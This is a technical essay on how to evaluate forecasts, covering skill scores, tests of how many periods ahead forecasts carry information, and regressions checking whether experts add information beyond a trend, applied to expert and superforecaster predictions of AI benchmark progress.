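- The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.
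- A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.
- Individual participants failed to beat either a no-change rule or a rule that continued the current trend.
- Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat no change, but none that it beat the trend.

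Combining forecasts improves accuracy because people err in different directions. If two people give an event probabilities of 20% and 60% and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The forecast midway between them, 40%, scores 0.36. But combining forecasts cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and most participants erred in the same direction on AI progress.

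### Standing among forecasters

A score in standard deviations places a forecaster among the other participants. On each question, the analyst subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the spread:

standardised score = (group's mean score − forecaster's score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardises Brier scores for each question and day, because people who choose hard questions would otherwise look worse than people who choose easy ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use a similar score to rank forecasters over a season of a geopolitical tournament. To judge single forecasts, they subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the crowd's, taking the median of the preceding eleven forecasts by other people as the crowd's forecast.

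Neither method measures skill against a simple rule. Suppose the participants' mean Brier score is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one of them scores 0.25. That person is one standard deviation better than the mean. But if a trend rule scores 0.20 on the same questions, the person did worse than the rule, with a skill score of 1 − 0.25/0.20 = −0.25. Standardising also hides anything that affects everyone. If every participant's Brier score doubled, their standardised scores would be the same.

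An analyst can place a simple rule on the same scale by treating it as one more participant, but the result may differ from a skill score because questions on which people nearly agree get a great deal of weight. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is better than the rule's by 0.02 on a question where the group's standard deviation is 0.01, and worse by 0.20 on a question where the standard deviation is 0.20. The forecaster is ahead by half a standard deviation on average, but their average Brier score is worse by 0.09.

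In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a leaderboard for human and AI forecasters. *The Copier Line*, by a pseudonymous critic (Dominus, 2026), compares forecasters with a baseline that repeats the market price ForecastBench supplied with the question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Two came close, one of which was the superforecasters' median. AI models could therefore match superforecasters even if neither group forecasts better than the market price.

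### The four AI questions

Participants in the XPT underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also underestimated progress toward a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the corresponding logarithmic scores.

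| Outcome | Experts | Loss (bits) | Superforecasters | Loss (bits) | Experts' lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.22 | 9.3% | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 2.00 | 7.2% | 3.80 | 1.80 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.20 | 20.1% | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.54 | 2.3% | 5.44 | 1.90 |
| Mean | 24.6% | 2.24 | 9.7% | 3.74 | 1.50 |

The experts did better on every question, by 6.0 bits in total. The Olympiad result cost both groups the most.

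A benchmark has many possible scores, so the benchmark probabilities presumably refer to a score at least as high as the one that AI systems achieved. If so, the result itself defined the event, and a forecaster who gave 100% on every benchmark would have lost no bits. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose probability for "this score or higher" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, loses 1.44 bits per question on average. The experts lost 1.81 on the three benchmarks, which is not much worse, while the superforecasters lost 3.18.

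A lead of 6.0 bits means the experts' probabilities, multiplied together, are 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. Multiplying them is only valid if the four outcomes are independent, and they plainly aren't. The same advances in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks and helped with the Olympiad problems, so forecasters would have done well or badly on all four questions depending on whether they expected those advances.

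At the other extreme, the outcomes overlap as much as possible, so a world with an Olympiad gold medal almost always has the high benchmark scores too. The probability of all four outcomes is then the probability of the least likely one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts' probability is only 3.7 times as high, a lead of 1.9 bits. The real strength of the evidence lies between these extremes, and correcting for the overlap properly requires estimating how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

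The way the Olympiad question entered the set also favours people who expected fast progress. Forecasters had to predict the year of the first gold medal, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI systems had already won one. If they hadn't, the question would have stayed open, and the superforecasters' low probability would not yet have improved their score. Without this question, the experts' lead falls from 6.0 to 4.1 bits, before any allowance for correlation.

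### Parity overall and a lead on AI

The experts led on AI, but the two groups could still be equally accurate overall because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. If every question counts equally and the groups tie on the other 34, the experts would have to lead by 1.7 standard deviations on each of the four to be ahead by 0.18 standard deviations overall. A difference between 25% and 7% may be much smaller than 1.7 standard deviations if opinions varied widely within each group.

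The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on two questions about climate technology, expecting more progress on both. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

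This suggests that the experts may have led on AI simply because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and progress in AI happened to be fast. Alternatively, the AI experts may have known something about language models that superforecasters had missed. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations, especially as the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people.

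### Did the questions favour simple rules?

The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The failure to beat these rules may therefore reflect the choice of questions rather than the forecasters' ability.

For rare events the objection is largely right. Imagine twenty independent events that each have a 2% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows this and says 2% every time. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that always says 0% gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. Even over a very large number of such questions, the forecaster's skill score under the Brier score would be only 0.02. A few years without a catastrophe can't show whether people judged the risk well. (With the logarithmic score, a single catastrophe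 would give the 0% rule an infinite loss.)

The objection is weaker for slow-moving quantities. Participants could have forecast little or no change for carbon capture, but many forecast a large increase. That was a mistake, because part of a forecaster's job is to recognise which quantities will hardly change.

Neither point makes the no-change rule a good forecast for AI. Under that rule, benchmark scores would have stayed at their 2022 level and no AI system would have won a gold medal, so both groups were closer to the truth as long as they expected some progress. The relevant baseline for the experts' AI forecasts is the trend, and a result pooled from 38 questions on many topics, including hydrogen and nuclear weapons, cannot show whether they beat it.

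## Tests of how far ahead forecasts carry information

A forecast usually loses skill as the horizon grows, until it is no better than the long-run average of the target. Economists have developed tests to find the horizon at which this happens.

Always forecasting the long-run average gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the target. A forecast is informative if its expected squared error is smaller than that variance. The maximum informative horizon, h*, is the longest horizon at which the forecast is informative.

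Forecasts of US inflation illustrate how forecasters run out of information at longer horizons. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) plots the forecasts that professional economists made in each quarter of 2016. At the longer horizons, these settle at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average inflation rate of the previous twenty years.

Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, explain why. If forecasters use their information well, their errors are uncorrelated with their forecasts F, so

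Var(Y) = Var(F) + Var(Y − F).

Because the outcome's variance is the same at every horizon and errors grow with the horizon, forecasts must vary less at longer horizons. Good forecasters who know little about a distant year should give nearly the same number every time. In Isiklar and Lahiri's data, economists' forecasts of growth in Austria, Belgium and Denmark started between 2% and 3% two years ahead and moved apart as the target year approached.

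### Early estimates of the horizon

In 1976 the economist Charles Nelson proposed measuring predictability by

R²(h) = 1 − E(eₕ²) / Var(Y),

where eₕ is the forecast error at horizon h. This is a skill score based on squared error, with the long-run average as the baseline. The statistician Emanuel Parzen used the same comparison in 1981 to define how far ahead a series is predictable.

Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, replaced the long-run average with a forecast at a long horizon k and allowed any loss function L:

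P(j, k) = 1 − E[L(eⱼ)] / E[L(eₖ)], for j < k.

They applied this to US private investment, with k set at 40 quarters. The predictability of total investment was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% one year ahead and almost zero beyond two years. Among its components, changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable more than a year ahead, while the predictability of investment in structures was still above 20% five years ahead.

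Galbraith and Tkacz call the point at which forecasts stop carrying information the content horizon. According to Breitung and Knüppel, Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of GDP growth over the previous quarter contain little information beyond one quarter ahead, but for growth over the previous year the limit is about four quarters ahead. Their paper *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* reports that many published economic forecasts go well past the content horizon, which is rare in meteorology.

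Isiklar and Lahiri studied surveys of forecasters in 18 developed countries and concluded that forecasts of annual GDP growth have little value more than 18 months ahead. Their main baseline was a forecast that growth would be the same as in the previous year. The surveys beat it in 16 countries at 12 months but in only a minority at 24 months. Isiklar and Lahiri point out that the comparison was unfair to the forecasters at the longer horizons, because the baseline used the previous year's growth before anyone knew it.

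### Comparing squared error with the variance

An estimated horizon may be too long or too short by chance, and Breitung and Knüppel set out to supply a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that the forecast is uninformative at horizon h:

H₀: E(Yₜ₊ₕ − Fₜ₊ₕ)² ≥ E(Yₜ₊ₕ − μ)²,

where μ is the long-run mean. Testing it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, so an analyst can apply it to a survey without knowing how the participants made their forecasts.

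The Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasters' losses, fails here because the best forecast for somebody without information is the mean. For such a forecaster, the test compares two nearly identical forecasts. The average difference in loss and its standard error both shrink toward zero, and their ratio, the test statistic, no longer follows a normal distribution.

Suppose a forecaster says μ every time. The analyst doesn't know μ and uses the average of the n outcomes, Ȳ, as the baseline. No other constant fits those outcomes as well as their own average, so the forecaster always does slightly worse:

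Σ(Yₜ − μ)² − Σ(Yₜ − Ȳ)² = n(Ȳ − μ)² ≥ 0.

In large samples, the Diebold–Mariano statistic for this forecaster is distributed like half the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it cannot be negative. The usual 5% rule requires a value below −1.645. Uninformative forecasts therefore almost never pass, but many informative ones also fail. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, the usual test detected a weak signal in 12% of samples of 50 forecasts.

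They address this by working out how badly an uninformative forecaster should do. Dividing n(Ȳ − μ)² by the variance of the outcomes, adjusted for any correlation over time, gives a statistic that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The analyst calls a forecast informative if it beats the average or loses to it by so little that an uninformative forecast would rarely do as well. At the 5% level, this means a statistic below 0.0039.

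Forecasters have to estimate their models from limited data, and with a threshold so close to zero, small estimation errors can change the test's result. In simulations with 50 forecasts from a model first fitted to 200 observations, the test wrongly classified uninformative forecasts as informative 11.5% of the time.

In the published version of *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2021) add tests with a different baseline, the recursive mean. This is the average of the data available on each forecast date, so it doesn't rely on hindsight, unlike the average of the outcomes.

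### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Breitung and Knüppel's other approach is to fit a straight line through the outcomes and forecasts:

Yₜ₊ₕ = β₀ + β₁Fₜ₊ₕ + error.

If β₁ is zero, high forecasts are no more likely than low ones to precede high outcomes. The analyst tests this hypothesis against the alternative that β₁ is positive. The standard error has to allow for overlap, since two year-ahead forecasts made three months apart share nine months of surprises.

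Economists also use this regression to test calibration, by checking whether β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1. To test for information content, they leave β₀ free and check only whether β₁ is above zero. A forecaster who is always ten points too low can therefore pass the second test.

A forecaster who exaggerates can fail the squared-error test and still provide information. Suppose a target has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100, and the best possible forecast has a variance of 25 and a mean squared error of 75. A forecaster with the same information triples every departure from the mean, saying 65 when the best forecast is 55. Their mean squared error is 175, which exceeds the target's variance, so their forecasts are uninformative by the squared-error definition. But β₁, the slope from regressing outcomes on forecasts, is 1/3, and a reader could recover the best forecast by dividing each departure by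 three.

The two definitions agree for forecasters who use their information well. For others, the squared-error test measures the accuracy of the forecast as issued, while the regression test measures how informative it would be after a reader corrected its bias and scale. The regression test is also more reliable in small samples. In the simulation with 50 forecasts and 200 earlier observations, it gave a false positive in 2.4% of samples, and in 61% it detected the weak signal that the usual Diebold–Mariano test mostly missed.

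To estimate h*, the analyst tests each horizon in turn, starting with the shortest, and stops at the first one where the test does not reject the null hypothesis. The estimate is the horizon before that one.

### Results for economic forecasts

Breitung and Knüppel applied both tests to forecasts collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics for the G7 countries and the euro area. The forecasts are averages over each country's panel, for horizons of up to six quarters. They mostly cover 1996 to 2016, which gives at most 79 observations per series. A horizon of 0 means the current quarter, whose figures are not yet published, and −1 means that even the forecast for that quarter was uninformative.

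| Target | Median h* in quarters, squared-error test | Range | Median h* in quarters, regression test | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous quarter | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Consumer prices, change over a year | 3 | 2 to 5 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Private consumption growth over the previous quarter | 0.5 | −1 to 3 | 3 | 0 to 5 |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 to 6 |

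GDP forecasts were informative up to about two quarters ahead. The tests' results differ most for private consumption. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that biased forecasts are one reason, because only the squared-error test penalizes bias.

Inflation looks more predictable than GDP growth largely because of how the survey defines it. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, explain that a change over a year is roughly the sum of four quarterly changes. When someone forecasts the annual rate two quarters ahead, one of those four quarters is already over. Adding its known change to average values for the other three beats the long-run average without any insight into the future. They conclude that an h* of three quarters for the annual rate implies informative forecasts of the quarterly rate for the current quarter only. The same problem would affect a question about AI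 companies' calendar-year revenue growth if people answered it in June, when half of the growth had already happened.

Scheduled events can have a similar effect. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods with large changes in value-added tax in Japan and the UK, because governments announce such changes well in advance. When they put the Japanese periods back, inflation forecasts for Japan were informative at all six quarterly horizons.

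### What a failed test means

If 80% of a series' departure from its mean carries over to the next period, with random shocks added, the best forecast h periods ahead is the mean plus 0.8ʰ times the current departure. The correlation between that forecast and the outcome is also 0.8ʰ. With 40 independent pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation must be about 0.26 or higher to be statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

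| Periods ahead | Correlation | Share of variance explained | Approximate chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 64% | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41% | over 99% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 26% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 17% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 11% | 66% |
| 6 | 0.26 | 7% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1% | 16% |

The expected correlation is above the threshold up to five periods ahead and just below it at six (0.262 against 0.264). The ideal forecast contains some information at every horizon, so its true h* is infinite. An analyst might still report that the forecasts are informative for only five periods, because the signal at six is slightly weaker and can no longer be distinguished from noise.

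The estimated h* therefore depends on the amount of data. With about a hundred observations, the expected correlation would exceed the threshold up to eight periods ahead. With eight observations, the threshold is 0.62, and the same ideal forecast would seem informative for only two periods. Overlap between forecasts adds to the problem, because 40 overlapping forecasts contain less evidence than 40 independent ones.

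The sequential procedure also tends to stop early because one unlucky sample can end it. A forecast must pass five tests in a row to reach five periods, so its chance of getting that far is at most 66%.

Breitung and Knüppel found the same problem in a simulation based on US GDP growth, in which 42% of a departure from average growth carries over to the next quarter. The procedure detected information four or more quarters ahead in only 1–3% of samples, and most often detected it only one quarter ahead. Missing the information at four quarters matters little, because even the best forecast explains only 0.1% of the variance that far ahead. At two quarters it explains 3%, which the regression test detected in 20% of samples of 50 forecasts and 33% of samples of 100.

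Their analysis also gives a rough guide to how many forecasts are needed. If the number of forecasts times the share of variance explained is at least 10, either test has at least about a 93% chance of detecting the information. With 40 forecasts, the share must be at least 25%, and the ideal forecast in the example reaches that only up to three periods ahead.

A failure to reject means that the information is either absent or too weak to show up in the sample. The tests also assume a constant long-run mean, and Breitung and Knüppel cite a permanent shift in the mean as another reason to doubt a negative result.

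### Series with a trend

A series that keeps rising has no fixed mean to serve as a baseline, and its variance grows as the record gets longer. Nelson's R²(h) therefore approaches 1, however little the forecaster knows. Suppose a benchmark score rises by about ten points a year, and each year a forecaster predicts the latest score plus ten. Over a long record, the forecasts correlate almost perfectly with the outcomes because both rise.

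Breitung and Knüppel solve this problem by testing forecasts of changes instead of levels. If the latest score is 40 and the forecasts for the next two years are 52 and 60, the forecast changes are 12 and 8. The error in a forecast of the level h periods ahead is the sum of the errors in the h forecast changes, so the level is unpredictable only if those changes are jointly unpredictable. An analyst therefore has to test all h changes, which requires a forecast for each of the h periods.

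After differencing, the baseline is the average change. A forecaster who adds ten points every year predicts the same change each time, so their forecasts have no information content. To do better, an expert would have to anticipate which years will bring faster progress than usual. This is close to testing whether the expert adds anything to a trend. Differencing helps only if the changes have a stable mean, so it doesn't work for a benchmark where progress keeps accelerating or slows near the ceiling.

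Diebold and Kilian's measure also works for levels, because its baseline is a forecast for a definite later date, but a high value for levels does not mean that the changes are predictable. In a random walk, where every change is pure chance, the measure with squared error equals 1 − j/k, where j is the forecast horizon and k is the baseline horizon. For a forecast ten quarters ahead and a baseline of forty quarters, that is 75%. The value is high because the level has less time to move away from its starting point in ten quarters than in forty.

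### Discrimination at each horizon

Murphy's formula, which splits a score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, shows how the two tests are related. Let m be the average outcome that follows a given forecast F. For squared error the formula becomes

E(Y − F)² = E(F − m)² − Var(m) + Var(Y).

The exaggerating forecaster's mean squared error of 175 is the miscalibration (100) minus the discrimination (25) plus the uncertainty (100). A forecast's mean squared error is below the variance of the outcomes only if its discrimination is greater than its miscalibration. The regression test checks only for discrimination that a straight line can capture.

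An analyst can also calculate the discrimination of probability forecasts at each horizon and find where it reaches zero. Pohle did this for the Bank of England's inflation and GDP growth forecasts, each of which gives a whole distribution. At most points of the distribution, discrimination was considerable at short horizons and gradually fell toward zero at longer ones, after which miscalibration often rose. The forecasts were better in the lower part of the distribution than in the upper.

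Small samples make discrimination look too high. Suppose a forecaster gives ten different probabilities for ten questions. If an analyst groups the questions by probability, each group contains a single outcome and discrimination seems perfect. Broader groups reduce the problem but hide some real differences between forecasts.

### A ceiling at each horizon

The methods described so far measure the information in a particular set of forecasts. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, uses the logarithmic score to ask how much information any forecast could contain.

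A forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution of the target has an expected loss of H(Y), the entropy of the target. The best possible forecast from a body of information I has an expected loss of H(Y | I), the uncertainty that remains once I is known. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and I:

ceiling at horizon h = H(Yₜ₊ₕ) − H(Yₜ₊ₕ | Iₜ).

No method that uses only this information, however complex, can improve on the long-run distribution by more than this amount. Catt calls this ceiling forecastability and its values across horizons the forecastability profile. Catt credits the identity to a 2004 paper on climate prediction by Timothy DelSole.

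For a series like the one in the example, if the shocks are normally distributed and a share φ of each departure carries over, the ceiling in bits is

−½ log₂(1 − φ²ʰ).

With φ = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.74 bits one period ahead, 0.22 at three, 0.08 at five and 0.02 at eight. It falls smoothly and never reaches zero, so any cutoff has to be chosen. A companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026), sets a threshold for the smallest improvement worth having and lists all the horizons where the improvement would exceed it.

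A list of the horizons at which forecasts carry information is better than a single cutoff because information can disappear and return at longer horizons. One of Catt's examples is a monthly series with a yearly cycle, predicted from its latest value alone. The ceiling on the forecast's information is 0.20 bits one month ahead, close to zero at six months and 0.71 bits at twelve. Breitung and Knüppel's procedure, which stops at the first failure, would probably stop before six months and miss the most predictable horizon.

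Catt considers the method for estimating the ceiling most practical with at least 200 observations and no more than three past values as inputs. An annual or even monthly record of an AI benchmark has far fewer observations. Mutual information also equals the best possible improvement only under the logarithmic score, though a ceiling near zero rules out much improvement under other scores too.

### The forecaster's limit and the data's limit

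An uninformative forecast may mean that the forecaster missed something or that there was nothing to find. Catt separates the two by splitting the expected loss:

expected loss = H(Y) − ceiling + the forecaster's own error.

Dividing a forecaster's improvement over the long-run distribution by the ceiling gives the share of the available information that they used. In the example, a forecaster who gains 0.05 bits over the long-run distribution three periods ahead has used less than a quarter of the 0.22 bits available, so a better method would help. Eight periods ahead, even a perfect method would gain only 0.02 bits.

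More information can raise the ceiling on how predictable a series is, even when a better method cannot. In another of Catt's examples, a leading indicator makes a series predictable six to eight months ahead, although its own past values don't help predict those months. Announced tax changes also made Japanese inflation more predictable. A ceiling calculated from a benchmark's past scores would not apply to an expert who knew which models AI companies were training.

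When nobody can estimate how predictable a target is, comparing forecasts with those from another method gives partial evidence. Pohle found that a statistical model based on past values sometimes beat the Bank of England's GDP forecasts, so the Bank had probably failed to use some available information. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters clearly beat similar models even where its forecasts contained little information, which suggests that the target was hard to predict. This second result is weaker evidence, because an untried method might have done better still.

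Forecasts alone rarely show how far ahead they carry information. Isiklar and Lahiri found that the variance of forecasts of Japanese growth hardly changed between 24 and 15 months ahead. News from those months may have had little bearing on growth, or the forecasters may have failed to use it.

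## Whether experts add information to a trend

Anyone who expects AI to keep improving will forecast a benchmark's best score more accurately than its past average would, so this takes no expertise. The harder test is whether experts have added information, meaning knowledge about the outcome that isn't in the trend. An expert can have added information even when their errors are larger than the trend's.

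### The encompassing regression

Let F be the expert's forecast, T the trend forecast made on the same day for the same date, and Y the outcome. The analyst fits

Y − T = α + λ(F − T) + error.

In the regression Y − T = α + λ(F − T) + error, Y − T is how far the outcome landed from the trend, and F − T is how far the expert's forecast departed from it. The slope λ therefore measures how much of the expert's departure a reader should believe. Rearranging gives Y = α + (1 − λ)T + λF + error, so λ is also the expert's weight in the best weighted average of the two forecasts.

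- If λ = 0, outcomes are no higher relative to the trend when the expert goes above it than when the expert goes below. A reader should use the trend alone.
- If λ is between 0 and 1, the expert has information but departs too far. With λ = 0.4, a forecast ten points above the trend should raise the reader's own forecast by four.
- If λ = 1, a reader should accept the expert's departure in full, and the trend has nothing to add. Economists then say that the expert's forecast encompasses the trend.

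A slope above 1 means the expert departs too little from the trend, and a negative slope means the expert tends to depart in the wrong direction.

Four invented benchmarks show how an expert can lose to the trend and still improve on it.

| Benchmark | Trend | Expert | Outcome | Expert minus trend | Outcome minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 56 | +20 | +6 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | +10 | +5 |
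| C | 60 | 50 | 57 | −10 | −3 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 62 | −20 | −8 |

The expert misses by 9.5 points on average and the trend by 5.5, which gives the expert a skill score of −0.73. But the expert is on the right side of the trend every time. The fitted slope is 0.36, and adding 0.36 of each departure to the trend cuts the average miss to 1.0. (The slope comes from the same four outcomes, so the miss on new questions would probably be larger.)

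When the intercept is zero, the expert has a lower mean squared error than the trend only if the slope λ is above ½. With d = F − T and y = Y − T, the condition E(y − d)² < E(y²) simplifies to E(dy)/E(d²) > ½, and the left side is λ. An expert whose slope is between 0 and ½ does worse than the trend on a skill score but still adds information.

### Two related regressions

The previous section regressed outcomes on forecasts, Y = β₀ + β₁F + error. This is called the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz. It contains no rival forecast, so someone who copies the trend on a rising benchmark seems very well informed. In the encompassing regression, that person's departures from the trend are all zero, so the slope on them can't be estimated.

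Ray Fair and Robert Shiller proposed including both forecasts, each measured as a change from the latest known value Y₀:

Y − Y₀ = α + β₁(T − Y₀) + β₂(F − Y₀) + error.

The two weights need not add up to 1. If they do, this is the encompassing regression with λ = β₂. Letting the sum vary helps when the trend is consistently too slow, because β₁ can then rise above 1 and β₂ measures only what the expert adds to a steeper trend. But the two forecasts usually rise together, which makes their weights hard to separate. If the trend predicts the same rise every year, the regression can't distinguish the trend's weight from the intercept.

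Whether experts seem to add information can also depend on which trend they are compared with. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts and those of others. His early forecasts often lay halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress then followed the faster one. Suppose the slow trend predicts a rise of 20 points and the fast one 40, an expert predicts 30, and the score rises by 40. Over many questions with these proportions, λ is 2 against the slow trend, which makes the expert look too timid, and 0 against the fast one, which makes the expert look uninformed.

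### What AI data lack

The regression needs many forecasts of the same kind at the same horizon. AI surveys have mostly supplied one forecast per question, so analysts must pool different benchmarks and assume that one slope fits them all. They must also assume that the errors in expert forecasts and trend extrapolations will follow the same pattern over time. If progress speeds up, a trend that used to be slightly too high becomes too low, and a slope estimated from the old errors may not apply to the new ones.

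Benchmark ceilings cause a different problem. When the trend forecast is close to 100%, the expert's forecast and the outcome can hardly differ from it except by being lower. Forecasters who foresee the ceiling may still misjudge how fast scores will approach it. Epoch AI reports that some participants in the AI Digest survey forecast scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified. They expected the benchmark to saturate quickly because scores usually climb fast in the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI broadly accepts this argument and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at about 81%.

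The last requirement is that outcomes don't all move together. If n results have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The n results are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size.

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
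| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If questions from the same year have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, forty of them count as about three independent questions, and adding more can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Forty questions spread evenly over ten years count as about 21 independent ones, if each year's news is independent of the last.

This formula applies to averages, such as the mean difference between the expert's and the trend's scores, but not to the slope λ. If a new training method lifts every benchmark score by six points, the intercept absorbs the increase and the slope stays the same. Forty questions from one year can therefore show whether experts know which benchmarks will outpace their trends, but not whether they know that AI as a whole will.

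### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to supplying the right data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The first three surveys included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

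The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Each monthly survey has five or six questions with written resolution criteria. Participants answer with a probability, a single number or, for most quantities, a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Many questions cover several horizons, such as the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute scores forecasts with proper scoring rules and pays prizes for accuracy. It plans to repeat earlier questions from the second year, and to examine whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the long run.

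Even so, the encompassing regression will have few observations for years. A question asked once a year for three years gives three forecasts at each horizon. The topics also change from wave to wave, and some have no trend to compare with the experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, covers a wave with questions about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population.

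The starting values on the survey pages can be wrong, as with revenue in the AI Digest survey. Participants saw 2% as the share of US work hours that people do with help from generative AI, but a later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. For a fair comparison, a trend forecast would have to start from the 2% that participants saw.

Murphy and colleagues also compared respondents with the experts they had invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, were 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers hardly changed the main results. But reweighting can't supply what the laboratory staff who didn't respond know about models still in training, which could add information to a trend.

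### First comparisons with outcomes

No report scoring the panel's accuracy seems to have appeared by late October 2026. The institute and Todd, who is himself a panelist, have made comparisons on single questions. One covers LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, and another covers the 80% time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

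| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

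These forecasts look much too low, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from the programming result that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. But according to a reader's comment under the article, that result rests on only fifteen problems in the hard set, so 33% means five correct answers and the median forecast corresponds to about two.

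Comparisons made before a forecast's date also favour this conclusion, because the best score so far can pass a low forecast at any time, but a high forecast can't be proved wrong until the date arrives. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October.

None of this shows whether the experts beat a trend or added information to one. The METR question comes closest, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the starting value, 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. To reach Todd's forecast of 6 hours, it would have to double about every four months. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which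 trend to continue. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured 3.1 hours, which makes the slower rate look doubtful.

### Revisions of a probability

Repeated forecasts of a single event allow another kind of test, with no trend in it. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p₁ today that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and p₂ next month. If the forecaster uses their information well,

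E(p₂ − p₁ | everything known today) = 0.

A forecaster who expects to give a probability of 40% next month should already give 40% today. But upward and downward revisions need not be equally common. A forecast of 30% might have a nine-in-ten chance of falling to 28% next month and a one-in-ten chance of rising to 48%. The average is still 30%, although a small fall is much more likely than a large rise.

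An analyst can check how well forecasters absorb news by regressing each forecast revision on the one before. A positive slope means they absorb news too slowly, so a revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, while a negative slope means they overreact and later correct themselves.

If a forecaster's probabilities are well judged, the squared revisions up to and including the question's resolution should add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who moves ten times between 20% and 40% reaches 0.40 before the question resolves. One such case may be chance, but the same excess across many unrelated questions would suggest that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

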